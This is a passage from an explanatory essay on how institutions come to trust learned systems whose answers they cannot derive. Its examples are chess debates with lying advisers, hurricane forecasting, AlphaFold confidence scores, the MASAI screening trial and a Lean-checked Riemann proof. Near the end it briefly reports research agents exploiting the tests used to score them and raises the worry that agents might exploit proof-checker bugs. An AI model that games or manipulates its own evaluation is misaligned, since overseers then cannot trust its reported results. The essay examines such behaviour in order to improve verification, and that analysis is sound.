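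The team tested models from 2024 and did not test methods that retrain the whole model. Still, the researchers noticed the failures only because they had the true labels. Canavan and colleagues warn that where nobody has those labels, a method could fail without anyone noticing. The same warning applies to the 80% score on blog posts, which Wen's team could calculate only because the bloggers had stated their gender.

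### Chess players with lying advisers

In 2023, members of an online forum tried to test directly whether someone can use advice from experts when some of them are lying. A weak chess player faced a computer opponent too strong for the player but weaker than the three advisers. The advisers discussed every move with the player in a group chat. One wanted the player to win, and the other two secretly wanted the player to lose.

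In the first game, the player had a rating of very roughly 800 to 900, the advisers 1500 to 1600, and the computer perhaps 1200 to 1300. The player won without working out which adviser was honest. Near the end, the player thought there was a 70% chance that one of the liars was the honest one.

The liars had mostly recommended good moves in the first half to gain trust. At one point the honest adviser suggested a queen move that would have been a mistake, and a liar talked the player out of it. Later the honest adviser proposed a sacrifice to reach what looked like a winning endgame, but the player found it too suspicious to try. The computer also gave away a pawn.

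The second player was new to chess and lost despite having better advisers. The player made the fatal mistake of capturing a rook with a knight, which let the computer take the player's queen. The honest adviser called the move a horrible blunder, but time was short and the player followed a liar's suggestion. After the game, the player was sure that the adviser who suggested it had been lying.

The advisers in the second game could seldom discuss more than a move or two ahead with a beginner, so they argued from general principles. The honest adviser then found it harder to show why one suggestion was better than another, as one would expect if the advisers' skill lay in judging positions as a whole. But confusion over chess notation and the time limit also contributed to the loss, and the organiser never arranged a third game. Two games with different players, advisers and opponents can't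 show how often a weaker player would succeed.

A full game also lets the player judge advisers by how their earlier suggestions turned out. One forum member proposed testing a single move instead, in a position that confuses weak players but that strong players agree on. *AI debate* offered readers a similar test, in which a truthful adviser and a deceptive one argued in writing about one position. Readers had to choose a move and guess which adviser was lying.

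### Testing a skill that words may not carry

Single chess positions would make a good test if the advisers could not settle them by calculation. With enough time, the advisers could play out the game, and the judge would only have to follow the moves. To prevent this, the experimenter should choose quiet positions and limit how many moves ahead the advisers may discuss. The experimenter should also use a long engine search to establish the right answer.

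Some quiet positions still depend on principles that are easy to state. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) suggests a way to identify them. It used language models to find motifs, patterns that a position either has or lacks. Sets of ten motifs served as simple evaluators, with weights fitted on 200,000 positions. The evaluators were then tested on choosing between Stockfish's preferred continuation and a worse one. Motifs that generalised better also agreed with Stockfish more often, with a correlation of 0.66.

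An experimenter could collect positions where Stockfish gives a clear answer but the best set of motifs gives the wrong one, and compare debates about them with debates about positions where the motifs are right. If debate helps judges only when the motifs are right, it probably conveys principles that people can already state. The test would be more convincing with hundreds of motifs, since a position that ten motifs get wrong may depend on an eleventh that is just as easy to explain.

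Picking the man's retina from a pair of photographs involves no calculation. After their short lesson, ophthalmologists could do this 66% of the time, against the equivalent of 97% for the best network. Two models could argue over which photograph is the man's, pointing to any part of either photograph. If doctors who had taken the lesson then scored well above 66%, the debate would have conveyed something the lesson missed. The experiment would need about 320 independent judgments with the debate and 320 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 66% to 76%. A version with blog posts would be cheaper, since people start at 60% and the model reaches 80%, but readers can describe some of the clues in a blog post.

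The same photographs could test weak-to-strong training with human teachers. A trained doctor would be right about 61% of the time on single photographs. If the doctors' mistakes were random, a network could overcome them with roughly 20 times as many labels. But the doctors would all be using the same few signs, so their mistakes would follow a pattern. A network that fitted their labels perfectly would learn to read only those signs. Researchers could check the network's answers against the patients' records to see whether it had learned anything more.

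Researchers could test amplification by giving one team thousands of labelled photographs and another team only textbooks. Neither team would have a trained network, and each could divide the work however it liked before classifying new patients. The textbook team's results would show what deliberation can achieve without the data. The results from the team with photographs would show whether people who have the data can also find the right things to measure.

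## How working institutions trust predictions they cannot derive

Those experiments are still proposals, but weather forecasters, biologists, hospitals and mathematicians already rely on learned systems whose answers they could not have worked out themselves. They adopted these systems without first understanding them, and they use other checks, which differ by field.

### Hurricane forecasts

The US National Hurricane Center publishes official forecasts of where each hurricane will go and how strong its winds will be. Its forecasters used to rely on supercomputer models that solve the equations of moving air and heat, and on statistics from earlier storms. They began using AI models in June 2025, according to eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). In 2026 they added Google DeepMind's model, trained on large weather datasets, to some of their consensus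 aids, which combine several models into one forecast.

James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief, compared the 2026 forecasts up to 6 September with what the storms did. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports the results for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. DeepMind's model predicted tracks better than any other publicly available model, and beat the official forecast by as much as 30% at five days. Its intensity forecasts were only about as good as the official ones. The best intensity forecasts came from HCCA, an NHC aid that combines other models and corrects their biases.

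The model's success was not a one-season fluke. The Weather Network's *This AI weather model helped predict 2025’s huge hurricanes* quotes the NHC's own finding that in the eastern Pacific the model beat the official forecast and every consensus aid from two to five days ahead. Google DeepMind (2026) puts the average gain at about one day, so a three-day forecast is now as good as a two-day forecast used to be.

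The National Hurricane Center checks every forecast against what the storm did. It issues a forecast every six hours, so a storm that lasts ten days yields about 40 forecasts, and about 20 of them come early enough to have a five-day outcome. Those 20 provide far less evidence than forecasts of 20 separate storms would, because an error in one tends to recur in the next. But a season has many storms. The forecasts being checked are also the ones in use, so there is no separate test on which a model could do well and then behave differently in use.

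Checking forecasts against outcomes also exposed a serious failure, without anyone having to look inside the model. In 2025 the European forecasting centre's AI model predicted storm tracks about as well as DeepMind's, but its intensity forecasts were worse than simply assuming an average storm. Its accuracy on tracks was evidently no guide to its accuracy on intensity, even for the same storms. In August 2026 the model's developers introduced a simple correction that cut the intensity error to a third of its previous size when they tried it on the 2025 storms. Lowry warns that the correction does not yet cover the sets of forecasts that professionals prefer.

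#### What the forecasters add

Dan Brown, the NHC's operations chief, told the news agency AFP that hurricane specialists matter more than ever. They decide which models best capture a storm, blend them, and study live aircraft and satellite data to work out its current structure. Yet the specialists' five-day tracks were less accurate than DeepMind's, even though they had DeepMind's forecasts as they worked.

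Part of that loss is deliberate. Lowry says the NHC knowingly gives up some accuracy for consistency. Models can swing back and forth every few hours, and officials planning an evacuation need a forecast that changes gradually. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's track errors were much smaller than the NHC's, but its early forecasts jumped around. The forecasters therefore provide something valuable that the error figures do not measure, but those figures give little support to the idea that human review makes the model's tracks reliable.

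Human knowledge also contributed earlier. Brown points out that physics-based models built the baseline on which the AI models trained. Equations that people worked out by deliberation therefore helped produce the training data for a system that now forecasts better than the physics-based models do.

### Confidence scores for proteins

A biologist who looks up a predicted protein structure usually has no measurement to compare it with. AlphaFold 2 therefore gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT. The score estimates how well the distances from that amino acid to its neighbours would match a measured structure, averaged over four tolerances from 0.5 to 4 ångströms. AlphaFold 2 learned to make this estimate by comparing its predictions with structures laboratories had measured.

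Jumper and colleagues tested the confidence score on 10,795 protein chains whose structures were newer than any in the training data. On average, the true accuracy was 0.997 times the predicted accuracy, minus 1.17, so a chain with a predicted score of 90 would be expected to score about 88.6. The correlation was 0.76, which means the confidence score accounted for a little over half of the variation in true accuracy between chains. The score is therefore reliable on average but can still be wrong for a particular protein.

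The confidence score is also learned, and nobody can derive it any more than they can derive the structures. Biologists have reason to trust it because laboratories keep measuring new structures that could show it to be wrong. These measurements take months or years, and they cover only the proteins that laboratories choose and manage to measure. They do not cover redesigned binding pockets like the ones in the CDK2 experiment.

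### A trial of breast screening

Hospitals face a harder problem because a missed cancer may take years to appear. The Swedish MASAI trial dealt with this by randomly assigning 105,934 women to breast screening with or without AI. Without AI, two radiologists read every mammogram. With AI, a commercial system rated each mammogram's cancer risk from 1 to 10. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that mammograms rated 10 went to two radiologists and the rest went to one. The system also helped radiologists detect suspicious areas.

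*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. An interval cancer is one that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next screening round or within two years.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
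| Women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial mainly tested whether AI-supported screening was acceptably close to standard screening, allowing up to 20% more interval cancers. The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), and the upper end of that range is just inside the limit. The data are therefore compatible with an 18% increase, although several news reports described the result as a 12% reduction. The trial established that screening with AI is not much worse by this measure and may be better. AI support also reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

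#### Why the trial waited two years

The trial could have reported only that screening found 29% more cancers with AI, but that number is easier to inflate. The rates in the table imply about 420 cancers in total with AI and 355 without, including about 82 and 93 interval cancers. Random assignment should have given both groups nearly the same amount of disease, so the AI group probably had some cancers diagnosed earlier and perhaps some that would never have caused harm. Both kinds raise the number and percentage of cancers found, but women don't benefit from the detection of a harmless one. A fall in interval cancers is much harder to produce without catching dangerous tumours.

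The AI rating also determined which mammograms got a second reader, so it affected which cancers the radiologists could find. If researchers had graded the system only against the radiologists' findings, a cancer that both the system and the single reader missed would have counted as a correct negative. Following the women for two years provided a check that did not depend on the rating.

Getting that answer was slow and expensive. The first women joined in April 2021, and the final results appeared in January 2026. The difference in interval cancers was about 11 women out of more than 100,000.

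### The argument from aspirin

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine should not insist on explanations. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still do not know why lithium stabilises mood. London calls a general preference for simpler but less accurate models "a lethal prejudice", because patients may die from the extra errors.

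The history of surgery supports London's argument. For decades surgeons removed the whole breast and much of the surrounding tissue, on the plausible but mistaken theory that this would stop cancer from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed that less drastic operations worked as well.

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard reply in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (2023) that a more accurate system does not necessarily make patients healthier, though they accept that the comparison with drugs defeats the case for a complete ban on opaque systems. Doctors have to interpret a system's output, and people often reject an algorithm after seeing it make a small mistake, especially if they can't see how it works. So a less accurate system that doctors understand could do more good. They also cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who thinks interpretable models can often match opaque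 ones.

Rudin's claim is most plausible for records with meaningful entries, such as age and blood pressure. It looks weaker for retinal photographs, where hand-chosen features predicted a patient's sex much less reliably than the best network did.

The point about patients' health is stronger. Doctors trusted aspirin because people who took it felt better, whereas a network's accuracy on stored images is more like a laboratory measurement of a drug. Evidence comparable to that for aspirin would come from a trial of the whole arrangement, including how doctors respond to the system. Hatherley and colleagues could fairly say in 2023 that such evidence was lacking. The MASAI trial has since supplied some of it for one use, and the radiologists did not need an explanation of each rating.

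### A proof too long to read

On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge had found the proof with Anthropic's Claude. It is about 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Reading it nonstop at ten seconds a line would take one person about 5.4 years. One independently written checker accepted the whole proof in about 28 minutes (Sutherland 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

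The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified the proof as correct. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.) They had confirmed four things:

1. The Lean version of the hypothesis says what mathematicians mean by it. Experts had already vetted this statement for Mathlib.
2. The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people found on their own machines.
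3. The theorem at the end of the proof is exactly the vetted statement. Two independent programs compared them.
4. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accept every step.

Only the first of these required someone to understand the mathematics, and that person needed to understand the question rather than the proof. People could be certain of the result before anyone had followed every line of the proof.

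#### Checking the question

Even a short statement can contain an error that is easy to miss. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by a mathematician who works with Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. It says that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for natural numbers when *n* is at least 3, but Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

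Other theorems need far longer statements. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry, depends on some 5,600 lines of definitions. The post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the difficult definitions. Of 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not said that it did, but a reader who saw only that the code passed could easily have assumed so.

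#### Checking the checker

Proof checkers are programs and can have bugs. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that AI agents have become very effective at finding flaws in Lean's kernel, the small program that has to approve every step of a proof. A flaw could let a false proof through. Lean's developers responded by adding four more checkers. One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that it will never accept a false theorem, as long as standard set theory is consistent.

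Claude wrote con-leche and its proof under close supervision by the programmer Joachim Breitner. The same family of models thus produced both the Riemann proof and one of the programs that checked it. This would be a serious weakness if con-leche were the only checker, but the official kernel and checkers written by other people also accepted the proof. A false theorem would get through only if all of them shared the same mistake. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) says some people worried that agents might exploit a kernel bug to avoid writing a real proof. Breitner has not yet seen an agent try this without being told to.

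#### Understanding came later

On 25 November a group at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that six checkers accepted it. A person could read that many lines in about 211 hours without necessarily understanding the argument. Rubinstein has also drafted a 265-page guide for mathematicians, with help from several AI systems. It reduces the hypothesis to 13 simpler claims, none of which it yet proves outright.

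Slides from Lean (2026) describe how a team led by Johan Commelin verified a difficult proof by Peter Scholze "without fully understanding the proof". Scholze himself had lingering doubts about it. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) observes that even in ordinary mathematics, no researcher can personally verify every result. Researchers rely on colleagues and referees, but a proof checker is considerably more reliable than a tired referee.

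The certificate covers only the theorem. People have completely checked one product of a learned skill while knowing almost nothing about the skill. The certificate does not show that Claude's next mathematical hunch will be right or explain how Claude found the proof.

### When results are enough

The hurricane model and the Riemann proof are easy to trust because the check comes soon, covers a lot, and is beyond the system's control. A forecaster can compare hundreds of forecasts with what happened in a single season, and the forecasts can't affect the storms. A proof needs no track record because the checker examines every step. Confidence scores and breast screening meet these conditions less fully because their outcomes take longer to arrive and cover only some of the cases where people use the system.

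#### Long-range plans

Suppose an AI adviser recommends one of two energy policies and is right 60% of the time. An institution would need to see the results of about 190 recommendations to have an 80% chance of distinguishing the adviser from a coin flip at the usual standard of evidence. If each policy takes ten years to succeed or fail, and the institution tries ten at a time, that would take about 190 years, and the adviser would be obsolete long before then.

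One could instead grade the adviser on shorter-term predictions, such as next year's electricity demand. That would catch a careless adviser, but the European model's intensity forecasts show that skill at one kind of prediction may not carry over to another.

#### Rare disasters

A system that has never failed may not have run long enough to fail. If it has completed *n* independent trials without a disaster, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the risk per trial is below about 3/*n*. To show that an AI controller causes fewer than one disaster per 10,000 plant-years, engineers would need 30,000 plant-years without one, which would take a hundred plants 300 years.

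#### Systems that affect their own test

Recorded outcomes can also mislead when people's decisions affected them. Rich Caruana and colleagues described a network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It rated patients with asthma as lower risk than other patients because hospitals had been sending them straight to intensive care, where they received better treatment. The prediction fitted the records, but a hospital that used it to send asthmatic patients home would have withheld the treatment that had lowered their risk.

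That network had no aims. A system that tries to score well could do more damage if it can influence how it is scored, as Anthropic found when its research agents exploited the tests of weak-to-strong training. A hurricane model can't do this, but an agent that writes both software and the tests for it can, as can an adviser whose clients judge it by reports it writes. Collecting more results that the system has manipulated would only strengthen a mistaken belief in its reliability.

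#### Tasks without a clear result

Many important tasks have no outcome or proof that settles whether someone did them well. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to verify and on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. These are early results, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the evaluation as models improve.

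If the gap is real, it may exist partly because clear results let people check a system and also let developers train it. AI would then advance fastest where trust based on results works best. Open-ended work would improve more slowly and would still depend on human judgment, which amplification and debate are meant to extend.

The reviewers could reject the agents' papers because they could still see the papers' faults. An acceptance would be harder to interpret, because the paper might be good or might have faults that the reviewers could not find.
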